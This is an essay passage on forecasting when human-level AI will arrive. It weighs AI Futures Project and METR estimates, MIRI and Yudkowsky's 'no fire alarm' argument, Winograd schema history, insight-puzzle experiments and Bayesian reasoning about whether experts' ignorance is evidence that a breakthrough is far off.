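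One contributor to the discussion of Alexander's February 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten estimated that AI models could do tasks that take a person about six hours, and that this length was doubling about every five months. At that rate, models could do tasks that take a person a month of full-time work after two more years, and tasks that take a year after three and a half. Whether human-level AI has to handle month-long or year-long tasks therefore changes the forecast by only eighteen months.

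The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used to base its model on the length of tasks AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that this method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know what task length would correspond to an AI that could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would. They switched to other measures, such as how much AI speeds up the engineers who use it.

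The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo nevertheless brought forward his median date for AI that could replace programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

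On 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks of studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR published an estimate of how fast the company's models were improving. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, gives the figures. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on a combined test score before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of adjusting for test difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI's own help accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

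Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even in their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

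In some ways, AI now resembles the chain reaction in early 1942. Insiders have a number that is rising quickly and a rough list of what is holding it down. But Fermi knew that the pile would run when k reached 1, whereas nobody knows what test score a superhuman AI researcher would have. The public also cannot check much of the evidence. METR thinks that growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up, but it removed its detailed reasons from the published report, and the 80% is explicitly a guess. The extrapolations agree fairly well, but several use data from the same company, some of it self-reported. The evidence that progress has sped up is therefore much better than the evidence for 2027 in particular.

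### Is any level enough?

MIRI doubts that anyone can use such measures to predict when human-level AI will arrive. It mainly criticizes scaling laws, the finding that a language model's prediction errors fall smoothly as its size, training data and computing power grow. MIRI objects that the size of these errors gives no practically important information about what a model can do. It regards attempts to equate some amount of computing with human-level intelligence as almost pure speculation, though on a graph such a guess can look as solid as the carefully measured trend.

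MIRI quotes Yudkowsky's guess that developers need between zero and two more innovations as important as the transformer, the 2017 network design that language models are based on, to build AI smarter than people. If they need none, continuing existing trends may be enough. If they need one or two, the date depends on when somebody finds them, and having to find two could lengthen the wait considerably.

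MIRI gives a rough date anyway. It would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were more than twenty years away. That is more confident than Muehlhauser, writing on MIRI's website in 2013, thought reasonable. MIRI has no new method for calculating the date, and mostly cites how much AI has improved since 2013 and how much money and effort now go into it. That is a fair reason to change one's mind, but it means MIRI is relying on a trend it cannot measure.

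### Missing pieces

People who expect a longer wait for human-level AI now usually name something that current AI lacks, rather than arguing only that nobody knows how to build it. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Gary Marcus answers "Probably so", and he thinks the first general AI will combine today's neural networks with something else. Yann LeCun thinks it may well use neural networks, but not language models. In October 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, LeCun expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer, because he thought things in AI almost always take longer than expected. He ruled out the next year or two, and was right by any strict definition of human-level AI.

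The most common candidates for the missing piece are planning, learning from few examples and continual learning. A person making a sandwich breaks the task into smaller ones, such as fetching the bread, and changes the plan if the cat is in the way. People can also often learn something from a handful of examples, whereas DeepMind's program AlphaStar trained on 971,000 games between people, about eighteen years of continuous play, as part of learning to master the computer game StarCraft II. People learn all the time, while a language model largely stops learning when its developers finish training it.

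Where someone works seems to affect how much these gaps worry them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies, who may know more about what is coming but may also have more incentive to believe in it.

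A specific ability that AI lacks is better evidence that human-level AI is far off than a general statement that nobody knows how to build it, because people can check whether anyone is making progress on that ability. But MIRI recalls that twenty years ago researchers thought superintelligence was far off because AI could not recognise images, translate, write programs or play Go, and AI can now do all of these. AI did lack those abilities then, and the researchers who expected the problems to take decades were sometimes right. However, researchers solved the problems with a few general methods, and solved some in quick succession, so the number of missing abilities was a poor guide to how long the solutions would take.

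It is also hard to tell whether closing a gap needs a new idea. Readers discussing continual learning on Astral Codex Ten disagree. One considers it the main obstacle to AI that transforms science and the economy, and cites an argument by the researcher Steven Byrnes that nobody can turn a model trained by imitation into a true continual learner. Another suspects that companies could build one but see little point while they replace their models every few months. A third asks whether it matters if AI can outperform people at everything except a few odd tasks. One reply is that it does, because an AI that learned a hundred times more slowly than a person would need someone to show it a new job 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten. It could transform office work and still need people to teach it anything new.

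In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander accepts, for the sake of argument, the critics' premise that language models can never become general AI and that somebody must find a new approach. He estimates how long that will take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has gone on for a certain time will probably go on for about as long again. The last such advance, the transformer, is nine years old, so he puts the median wait for the next at nine years. If AI needs an idea as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is sixteen years.

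In the usual form of the rule, after *a* years have passed, the chance of waiting at least *t* more years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). If *a* is nine, the chance of waiting at least three more years is 9/12, or 75%, so there is a 25% chance that the idea arrives sooner. The same calculation for deep learning gives a 25% chance within a little over five years. Alexander concludes that even people who think AI needs a new paradigm should expect a 25% chance of getting one in the next three to five years, which is about as soon as believers in language models expect general AI.

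The formula also gives probabilities for long waits, which Alexander does not calculate. It puts a 25% chance on the next transformer-sized idea being more than 27 years away, and the same chance on the next idea as big as deep learning being more than 48 years away. Alexander would reply that the number of researchers has grown enormously and that AI will soon help them, so the rule probably overstates the wait. But the next big idea may not be the one that was missing. LeCun and Marcus, for example, consider transformers a wrong turn, even though they were a very big idea.

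Alexander also argues that needing a new approach would cause little delay. He thinks companies already have proposals and will try them as soon as bigger language models stop bringing results, and that progress will then resume. That has happened in computing before, but not reliably. Go programs gained little from faster computers between about 2000 and 2006, until programmers found a method that could use them, and no tokamak has beaten the 1996 record for the triple product. AI companies have so much money and so many researchers that they are better placed than Go programmers or fusion researchers were, which makes a long stall less likely. This is a reason not to infer from a missing piece that human-level AI is decades away, though it doesn't rule that out.

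### Acting without a date

Yudkowsky and Soares think the arrival date will probably stay unclear until it is too late for countries to do anything about it, so anyone who insists on knowing it first won't act in time. MIRI likewise wants policymakers to step in before they know how much time is left. Policymakers who wait for experts to agree will do nothing if that agreement doesn't come in time.

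Alexander calls the opposite habit the safe uncertainty fallacy, in which someone observes that nobody can predict what will happen and concludes that everything will be fine. He writes that people applied it to dates for years, treating "nobody knows when" as "not soon". He accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of applying it to consequences. Cowen had argued that nobody at the beginning of printing foresaw what it would change, that nobody can foresee what AI will change either, and that people should therefore go ahead. Alexander responds that if a hundred-mile-long alien starship were approaching Earth, people would have no idea what to expect and would not find that reassuring.

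The description is a little unfair to Cowen, who also had a positive argument. People went ahead with fire and printing without knowing where they would lead, and the results were good on the whole. If most powerful technologies turn out well, holding one back means losing benefits, even though nobody can say in advance exactly what they would be. Alexander answers that there is no agreed set of past cases to compare AI with. Earlier inventions did not wipe out humanity, but more intelligent human species did replace their predecessors.

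One of Alexander's readers argues that acting too early also does harm. The reader complains that money goes to AI research instead of to starving children, and that people give up artistic and intellectual projects because they expect AI to make them pointless. According to the reader, many of the same people say when challenged that the chance of such an AI might be only 25%, but that this is high enough to act on. The reader replies that they should then live as though politics, art and feeding children will matter in the other 75% of futures. Another reader answers that different people hold the two views, and that someone who puts the chance at 90% can honestly argue that 10% would be enough to justify a particular policy.

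Both are partly right, because how likely human-level AI must be to justify a precaution depends on how the precaution's benefits compare with its cost. If a measure is useful only if AI arrives within ten years, and its benefits would then be worth ten times its cost, it is worth taking when the chance of that arrival exceeds 10%. If the benefits would be worth only twice the cost, the chance must exceed 50%. Not knowing the date is therefore enough to justify research, monitoring and emergency plans, because they are fairly cheap and people can drop them later. Stopping an industry or giving up a career is harder to justify without an argument that AI is near. Lifland and colleagues offer one when they call for companies to pause or slow down now because a superhuman AI researcher may arrive in 2027.

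Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute the arithmetic, since they believe that AI smarter than people would be lethal, and no ordinary cost compares with that. If so, even a small chance of its arriving soon would justify very expensive precautions. But that conclusion depends on their view of the danger, and uncertainty about the date is not enough to support it.

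## Why a researcher's sense of difficulty can mislead

Researchers who say a solution is decades away are often reporting how hard the problem feels to them with their current knowledge and tools. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" gives several reasons to distrust that feeling as a guide to dates. He was writing about AI researchers, but most of his reasons would apply to any field.

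### Four sources of error

A researcher who lacks the key idea lacks it just as completely two years before the breakthrough as fifty years before. Yudkowsky accepted that people who say a breakthrough is fifty years away are sometimes right, but he objected that they would feel and say the same if it were two years away. The feeling does change eventually, since he also thought that Fermi could see how to build the nuclear pile three months before he started. The disagreement is about how early it changes. Wilbur Wright's gloom of August 1901 had largely lifted by that winter, two years before he flew, which is earlier than Yudkowsky's account suggests.

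Most people also judge from what an average researcher knows, but when a problem is solved depends on what the best-informed team knows. In November 1942, a physicist who had not seen Fermi's measurements had little more reason to expect a chain reaction than in 1940. This error can only make outsiders too pessimistic, because the leading team knows at least as much as they do. The error is larger when teams work in secret. Where researchers publish quickly, the leaders are seldom far ahead, and a careful reader of the journals who thinks that nobody is close will usually be right.

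Researchers judge a problem's difficulty by today's tools, but whoever solves it will use later ones. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years before 2017 the whole research community could do no more with neural networks than one graduate student could do in a week in 2017. The most common answer was five, which he thought was about right, though he did not know the respondents' credentials. Suppose a problem would take a team thirty years with present tools, but better tools double the team's speed every five years. The team would then finish in about twelve years. This calculation assumes that the amount of work is known. If the problem needs an idea that nobody has had, faster tools let people try more ideas, but nobody can say how many they will have to try.

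Finally, work at the frontier always feels hard. Once a task becomes easy, leading researchers leave it to students and move on, so they are about as frustrated in a fast-moving field as in a stagnant one. Yudkowsky suspected that Rutherford called atomic energy moonshine partly because splitting atoms was so laborious in 1933. That is a guess about Rutherford's state of mind, and he had a better reason to dismiss atomic energy, which was that nearly all the particles in his beams missed their targets.

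These errors would all make researchers overestimate the wait, or at least leave them unable to tell a long wait from a short one. They don't explain why early forecasters of fusion power and AI were far too optimistic.

### A question for a panel

Yudkowsky once attended a conference where a panel of famous AI researchers mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more hesitantly than they had spoken before. One said a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said programs would not score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, on which a recent result had been between 50 and 60%.

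A Winograd schema tests whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2010, believing that a program would need common sense to pass it. A program that guesses gets 50%.

Both predictions seem to have come true. In October 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that the Winograd schema prediction had a year left. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best score on the standard set was 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. The panellist was therefore right, but probably by less than a year. The dishwasher prediction is harder to judge because nobody specified how many dishes or whose kitchen, but no robot was reliably emptying household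 dishwashers by early 2019.

Yudkowsky also reported a big breakthrough on Winograd schemas a few months after the panel, and cited as an example a paper with scores of up to 70%. That is hard to reconcile with *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), which dates the first better-than-chance score on the original sentences to 2018 and puts it at 57.1%. The 70% may have come from a smaller or easier set of schemas.

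Yudkowsky concluded from the silence that the panellists had no model of future progress at all. He thought that anyone who could say what would be impossible for decades should have a list of lesser things that would be impossible for two years. But he had asked for the *least* impressive impossible thing, which is a much harder question than whether some distant goal is out of reach. Someone can be sure that London will not reach 50°C next summer without being able to name the lowest temperature it will not reach. The panellists' hesitation shows that they could not tell exactly where the limit was, but they may still have had good reason to think that human-level AI was well beyond it. The story also comes only from Yudkowsky, who was arguing against them.

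The history of the test is better evidence that experts misjudge difficulty. Its creators thought that schemas would be easy to write and hard to solve. But Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, could produce only about three an hour, and the collection never grew beyond a few hundred. Programs passed the test within a decade, as some colleagues had expected. In 2011 Ed Hovy told one of the creators that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he got the 72.5%. The same year, Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's creators, now agree that passing it does not demonstrate common sense. The creators had judged how hard the test would be for the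 kind of program they imagined, but the programs that passed worked differently.

### How close a solution feels

Psychologists have tested on a small scale whether people can feel a solution coming. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, gave students algebra problems from a school textbook and a set of insight problems, puzzles that look impossible until the solver sees them in a new way. In one puzzle, a prisoner has a rope half as long as he needs to escape from a tower. He divides it in half, ties the two parts together and climbs down. (He split it lengthwise.)

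The students had four minutes for each problem. Every 15 seconds they marked a line running from "cold" to "hot" to show how close they felt to the answer. The comparison included only the 39 of 73 students who had correctly solved at least one algebra problem and one insight puzzle slowly enough to rate their progress. During the last minute before a correct answer, their ratings rose gradually on algebra and very little on the insight puzzles.

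The difference did not hold for every pair of problems. Metcalfe and Wiebe measured it with a gamma correlation, which is the share of pairs that come out in the expected order minus the share that come out in the reverse order. The average was 0.35, so the algebra problem had the steeper rise in roughly two pairs out of three. In a smaller experiment that used multistep puzzles instead of algebra, gamma was 0.26, which corresponds to 63% of pairs.

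Before starting, the students had also ranked five algebra problems and five insight puzzles by how likely they thought they were to solve them. For algebra, the rankings had a correlation of 0.40 with what they later solved, which means they ordered about 70% of pairs correctly. For the insight puzzles, the correlation was 0.08, or 54% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The share of all the students who solved a puzzle was a much better guide than a student's own ranking to whether that student would solve it, with a correlation of 0.77.

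The students in this experiment were too optimistic, expecting to solve 59% of the insight puzzles but solving only 34%, so it is poor evidence that experts are too pessimistic. In an earlier study by Janet Metcalfe, people's ratings of how close they felt to a solution hardly changed before most correct answers but tended to rise before wrong ones.

The result is also partly circular. Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that they had no clear definition of an insight problem, and had felt free to drop puzzles that people in previous experiments had solved by working through them steadily. They proposed that in future a sudden jump in the ratings should be the definition. Under that definition, nobody feels an insight coming because psychologists wouldn't call a solution an insight if people had felt it coming. A forecaster would then find it hard to tell whether an open problem is an insight problem,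 and nobody can check the ratings until someone solves it.

### Later experiments

Later researchers tried to avoid this difficulty by using only one kind of problem and asking people after each one whether the answer had come with an "Aha!" experience. The results are mixed.

Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, showed 51 students videos of magic tricks and asked how each was done. They found no difference in warmth between solutions that came with an "Aha!" and those that didn't. On a 100-point scale, average ratings rose by about three points before the first kind and by less than one point before the second. So Metcalfe co-authored a failure to replicate her own best-known finding. But the test was weak, because only 212 trials had enough ratings to analyse, and those had three or four ratings each,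 whereas the 1987 experiments had allowed up to 40. The result also offers little reassurance about people's sense of progress, because the ratings were nearly flat for both kinds of solution.

Two years later, Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, did find a difference. They gave 36 people sets of three words and asked for a fourth that combines with each, as "horse" does with "power", "shoe" and "radish". About every five seconds, people rated their "warmth", or how close they felt to a solution, from 0 to 4. Over the last three ratings before a correct answer, warmth rose by 2.59 points for solutions that came with an "Aha!" and by 1.43 for solutions without one.

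These figures also help show how little warning people had. The scale stops at 4, so the average rating before an "Aha!" solution cannot have been above 1.41 three ratings from the end. On puzzles that people never solved, the average stayed between 0 and 1. Someone who gave a low rating could therefore have been about ten seconds from the answer, or might never have found it. The last rating before a solution was much higher, so people usually had some warning, but only a few seconds.

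The "Aha!" reports also have problems. Kizilirmak and colleagues told people that an "Aha!" meant understanding the solution suddenly, so anyone who noticed a jump in their own warmth had a reason to report one. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, gave four puzzles to 377 students and found the strongest "Aha!" ratings among people whose first move was correct. On the usual theory, the ratings should have been strongest among those who started wrong and had to rethink the problem. If people say "Aha!" mainly because they are pleased to have got the answer, these reports are a poor way to identify insights.

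The best evidence that a sense of difficulty is informative comes from a study of picture-and-word puzzles in Russian. Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues (2024), in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, had 160 people rate each puzzle's difficulty from 1 to 7 after looking at it for five seconds. Among puzzles that people didn't solve almost at once, the average rating was 4.0 for those they later got right, 5.0 for those they got wrong and 5.5 for those they never answered. For correct answers, each extra point of difficulty went with about two and a half more seconds of work when people felt no "Aha!", and a little under two more seconds when the feeling was strongest. So people's first impressions were informative even about solutions that felt sudden, though slightly less so.

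The difficulty ratings fell once people had found the answer, and fell furthest after a strong "Aha!". Something similar may have happened after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, when some people decided that the problem had been easier than everyone thought. This effect could also distort forecasts. Solved problems seem easier in hindsight, so a researcher who compares an open problem with them will think the open problem is unusually hard.

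### From four minutes to forty years

Metcalfe and Wiebe took up a suggestion that small puzzles might model scientific discovery. The comparison is reasonable for one researcher looking for one missing idea, but a whole research field differs from a student working on a puzzle in several ways.

The student knows that the problem has an answer, but researchers often don't know whether theirs does. Metcalfe and Wiebe mention the mathematicians who tried for centuries to derive Euclid's fifth postulate from the others, which cannot be done. A field also has many people in it, and some may feel close to a solution while the rest don't. A field can also measure its progress instead of relying on feelings, as Fermi did with k, the neutron multiplication factor. And the missing piece may be a material or a budget, which a sudden insight can't supply.

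Wilbur Wright thought of wing warping while idly twisting a box, and nothing in the preceding weeks would have told him the idea was coming. But from the autumn of 1902, when the brothers could control a glider, they had a list of things to build and good reason to feel that they were getting closer. The puzzle experiments are relevant to the wait for a key idea, but much less so to the work that follows, which took the Wrights fourteen months and usually takes longer. Researchers can therefore expect more warning of a solution than a student with a rope puzzle, provided that a good deal of work remains once someone has the key idea.

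On balance, the puzzle results make it more plausible that researchers can't sense when they are close to a key insight. But they don't show how many years of a field's history correspond to the last 15 seconds before a student's answer.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experts' intuitions are excellent in some fields and nearly worthless in others. The psychologist James Shanteau argued in 1992 that the difference depends mainly on the task. According to his list, which Armstrong and colleagues reproduce, experts judge well when what they are judging stays the same, the task repeats, they can break it into parts, and they find out whether they were right. They do badly at unique tasks with no feedback. Armstrong and colleagues also cite work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, which found that performance drops steeply when feedback is missing or slow.

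Predicting the date of a breakthrough is almost the worst case for expert judgment. The expert makes the forecast once, learns the result decades later if at all, and never faces the same problem again. Armstrong and colleagues find that predictions of when AI will arrive clearly have only one of the favourable traits on Shanteau's list, which is that everyone expects some errors. Muehlhauser's 2013 article for MIRI, which uses the same research, contrasts these predictions with astronomers' predictions of eclipses, which are accurate even centuries ahead.

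Researchers find out within weeks whether an experiment worked or a program ran faster, so they may become good judges of what will work next month. But they may also rely on the same intuition to predict what will happen over decades, where they have never had feedback on their predictions.

According to Armstrong and colleagues, managers are often quite good at estimating how long an ordinary project will take, as long as they are not directly involved in it. This fits the 1987 experiment, in which other people's results predicted a student's success better than the student did. For human-level AI, we have no records from other civilisations showing how long it took them to build it. Experts can still improve their judgement by breaking a problem into parts and estimating each one separately, as Armstrong and colleagues and Muehlhauser both recommend, but this works better when the parts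 are known.

### Problems that grow

Some problems have parts that people discover only by solving earlier ones. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a Second Thoughts essay from about 2023, uses self-driving cars as its main example. In 2007, driverless cars did well in a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, and companies began spending billions of dollars on the technology. Sixteen years later, their cars had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel but were still not ready for general use.

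Engineers building self-driving cars knew from the start about rain, potholes and roadworks, but each improvement revealed further problems. A car had to stay in its lane before it could encounter windblown rubbish, and it had to cope with rubbish before it could cover enough miles to encounter many fire engines. Hardly anyone foresaw that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. One car drove into a construction site and stopped in wet concrete. Estimates of the remaining work therefore grew even as the cars got better.

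Waymo has since built a driverless taxi service in several American cities, while General Motors stopped funding its subsidiary Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. Self-driving cars were therefore possible but not close in 2007. An engineer impressed by the contest would have expected them much too early, and one who gave up in 2023 would have done so when a limited service was already starting to work.

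Second Thoughts describes cancer research in similar terms. Researchers found drugs that attacked tumours, then learned that the same drug could work for one patient and fail for another, because cancer is many diseases. They also had to get drugs into solid tumours without harming healthy tissue, and stop tumours from mutating to resist the drugs. A researcher from the 1970s would find today's treatments miraculous, but cancer is still the second most common cause of death in the United States.

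The founders of AI made this kind of mistake in 1955, when they judged how difficult a task would be for a computer by how difficult people find it. No one yet knew that tasks any child can do are often harder for computers than advanced calculation, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. Armstrong and colleagues point out that one of IBM's most advanced computers of the time had a memory of 73,728 bits, so anyone who expected to build human-level AI on such machines was assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary.

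Second Thoughts concluded that human-level AI was probably decades away, partly because language models then did well only at tasks that a person could finish in a few minutes without revising. That was a reasonable description of the models of 2023. By 2026 models could complete software tasks that take people hours, so they overcame this obstacle much faster than the essay predicted. The general argument that problems grow as people work on them is still sound, but it doesn't show how much any given problem will grow, or how quickly new tools will deal with the new parts.

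### Naming the obstacle

A sense of difficulty deserves more weight when the researcher can say what the difficulty is. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who doubted the early AI optimists, identified a real obstacle in 1965 when he argued that computers could not deal with the inherent ambiguity of human language. He also pointed out that early successes in the field's short history had repeatedly led to lofty claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment. Armstrong and colleagues think his criticisms could have improved AI research if he had been less rude.

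Levesque's 2010 test involved the same obstacle, since a Winograd schema is an ambiguous sentence that people understand without effort. In a 2016 contest, no program did much better than chance. By then, people who followed Dreyfus in expecting a long wait had been right for half a century.

In 2018 the obstacle looked much the same as before. Researchers already had the approach that would overcome it, which was to train a large language model on a lot of ordinary text and then on sentences of this kind. According to Kocijan and colleagues, the systems of this type that researchers tried that year on a related set of sentences did no better than always giving the most common answer. A specialist who had read those results could have named the obstacle exactly and reported that the newest method had just failed to overcome it. In June 2019 a similar system scored 89% on the same set.

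## How much evidence ignorance gives, and how to give dates without a trend

Suppose a specialist reports that every known method for solving a problem has failed. How much this should change a forecast depends on how often specialists would make such a report when a solution is near, compared with when it is far off.

### Whose ignorance it is

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that somebody will solve a certain problem within five years, then learns that nobody she knows sees how to do it. If the solution is more than five years away, she was certain to hear this. If it is nearer, she had an 80% chance of hearing it, because her acquaintances would probably not see the answer coming until the last year before the problem was solved. Out of 100 such problems, 20 would be solved within five years, and her acquaintances would be stumped by 16 of those and by all 80 of the others. Her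 estimate should therefore fall from 20% to 16 in 96, or about 17%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly. She multiplies her starting odds, 20 to 80, by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.8 to 1, and gets 16 to 80.

Now suppose she hears "We don't see how" from the leading team, which would usually see how to solve the problem about four years before it is solved. If the solution is near, there is only a 20% chance that this team sees no way to reach it. Her new odds are 4 to 80, so her forecast should fall by three-quarters, to about 5%. Hearing the same thing from her acquaintances should cut her original estimate by only a sixth.

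If a near solution is equally likely to arrive at any time in the five years, the figures of 80% and 20% follow from the length of the warning. With one year's warning, someone will have seen no sign of the solution yet in four cases out of five. Past breakthroughs give some idea of how long the warning can be.

| Problem | Early sign | Time from the sign to the solution | Chance of a solution within five years, if it was 20% and there is no such sign |
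|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, October 2026 | 45 days | 19.6% |
| Powered flight | A glider the pilot could fully control, October 1902 | 14 months | 16% |
| Nuclear chain reaction | Discovery of fission, January 1939 | 47 months | 5% |
| Fermat's last theorem | Ribet's link to a conjecture about curves, 1986 | 8 years | 0% |

The table makes ignorance look more informative than it was, because the signs were chosen in hindsight. Fermi knew about fission in early 1939 and still put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Very few people outside the Wrights' circle knew about the glider. If people recognise such signs only half the time, the 5% in the third row becomes 13%.

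Lack of warning is most informative about the immediate future. Someone who expects a year's notice before a solution and has had none can nearly rule out a solution in the next twelve months, but has no new reason to think one more likely in the fifth year than in the second. So Yudkowsky can be roughly right about five-year forecasts while a researcher who says "not this year" is also right.

Asking more people also doesn't help much. If ten acquaintances each had an independent 80% chance of missing a near solution, and none of them saw one, the forecaster's probability that a solution is near would fall to 2.6%. But people who have read the same papers and lack the same idea are not independent, so the right figure may be close to the 17% she would get from asking one of them.

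### If seeing the key would count, not seeing it must count too

In the first example, the forecaster had a 4% chance of hearing that an acquaintance saw how to solve the problem. That would have raised her estimate to 100%, since nobody in the example sees a solution more than five years ahead. She had a 96% chance of hearing that nobody did, which lowered her estimate to 16.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 20%, which was her starting estimate.

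*Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes the general rule of the same name, under which a low probability of strong evidence in one direction must balance a high probability of weak evidence in the other. Anyone who would bring a forecast forward on learning that a team had found the key to a problem must therefore push it back, at least slightly, on learning that no team has. Not knowing the key gives no evidence about timing only if learning that a team had found it wouldn't change the forecast either.

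In some fields, not knowing how to solve a problem is almost no evidence that the solution is far off. Suppose the forecaster's acquaintances are excitable, and wrongly believe they see a solution to one in five of the distant problems. Then 16 of the 20 near problems look hopeless to them, and so do 64 of the 80 distant ones. Whether they are pessimistic or optimistic about a problem, the chance that it is near stays at 20%. Fusion physicists in 1958 may have been something like this. But Yudkowsky did not think this was true of the best-informed people, because he accepted that Fermi could see how to build the pile three months before he started. If experts get three months' warning, their not seeing a solution lowers the chance of one within five years from 20% to 19%. So on his account ignorance is evidence, but so little that a forecaster could reasonably ignore it.

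Yudkowsky had explained the principle ten years before his essay on fire alarms. In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), he discusses Earl Warren, later governor of California, who told a congressional hearing in February 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". Warren took it to mean that they were saving their sabotage for a co-ordinated attack. Yudkowsky replies that a secret group of saboteurs might well wait, but the absence of sabotage is even more likely if there is no such group, so it was evidence that none existed. The strength of such evidence depends on how likely the thing would be to leave signs if it existed. Fossils form so rarely, for example, that a gap in the fossil record is very weak evidence of absence.

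One reader commenting on *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* points out that there could have been no saboteurs, disorganised ones or disciplined ones. Quiet favours disciplined saboteurs over disorganised ones, but it favours no saboteurs over either. Georgy Flyorov's inference from the missing fission papers in 1942 was sound for a related reason. Physicists had been publishing freely on fission and would have continued if nobody had stopped them, so silence was more probable if the work had become secret. If Flyorov had found the usual papers, he would have had less reason to suspect a bomb project, whereas an act of sabotage would hardly have reassured Warren.

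The same test applies to people who follow AI. A comment on *Seek fair expectations of others' models*, a response to the 2017 essay, objects to forecasters who push back their date for human-level AI when AI disappoints them but never bring it forward when AI succeeds. After each success, they decide that the task was easier than it had looked. Sometimes they are right, as they mostly were with Deep Blue. But if no success could change a forecaster's date, failures shouldn't change it either.

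Sarah Constantin, who then worked on applications of machine learning, made a more practical objection in her reply to Yudkowsky. She agreed that the best-informed team determines the date, and that a secret laboratory might be far ahead of everyone else. But she argued that this is always possible, and that seeing no sign of such a laboratory is weak evidence that there isn't one. New papers at the top conferences also amazed her about equally often with what AI could do and with what it still couldn't. She would not have expected that balance if secret research had been far ahead, unless the researchers were hiding it very cleverly.

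That is a good argument against a large, general lead, but it works less well against a single idea that one group has had for a few weeks, which would not change the balance of surprises at a conference. Constantin was also more careful about dates than most critics. She admitted that the dates she gave under pressure had contradicted each other, and said she could not predict how long new theoretical breakthroughs would take. Her one confident claim was that ideas already published in 2017 would not be enough to produce strong AI in five to ten years, a period that ends in October 2027 at the latest.

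### One missing idea or several

If you roll a twenty-sided die once a year, the expected wait for a 1 is always twenty years, but the chance of rolling a 1 is 23% within five years and slightly better than even within fourteen.

The die represents a problem that needs one idea, which somebody is equally likely to have in any year. Many problems need several ideas, and researchers can sometimes find the second only after the first. If each idea takes five years on average (a rate of 0.2 a year), the chance of finding them all within five years falls quickly as the number still missing rises.

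| Insights still missing | Average wait | Chance of finishing within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 63% |
| 2 | 10 years | 26% |
| 3 | 15 years | 8% |
| 4 | 20 years | 2% |

With four insights missing, the average wait is twenty years, the same as with the die. But the chance of success within five years is only 2%, compared with 23% for the die, because all four insights would have to come in that time. A researcher who knows that four ideas are missing, and that each depends on the one before, has good reason to say the solution isn't close. Here, not knowing how to solve the problem does imply that the solution is far off, although it would be more accurate to say that the researcher knows a great deal about what is missing.

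Two of the assumptions matter as much as the number. If four teams can each look for one of the four ideas at the same time, the chance that all of them succeed within five years is 16%. The rate of 0.2 a year may also be wrong. The Wrights needed better control, better figures for lift and a theory of propellers, and found all three within about two years of the dismal train journey in 1901. At two ideas a year, a team has a 99% chance of finding four within five years.

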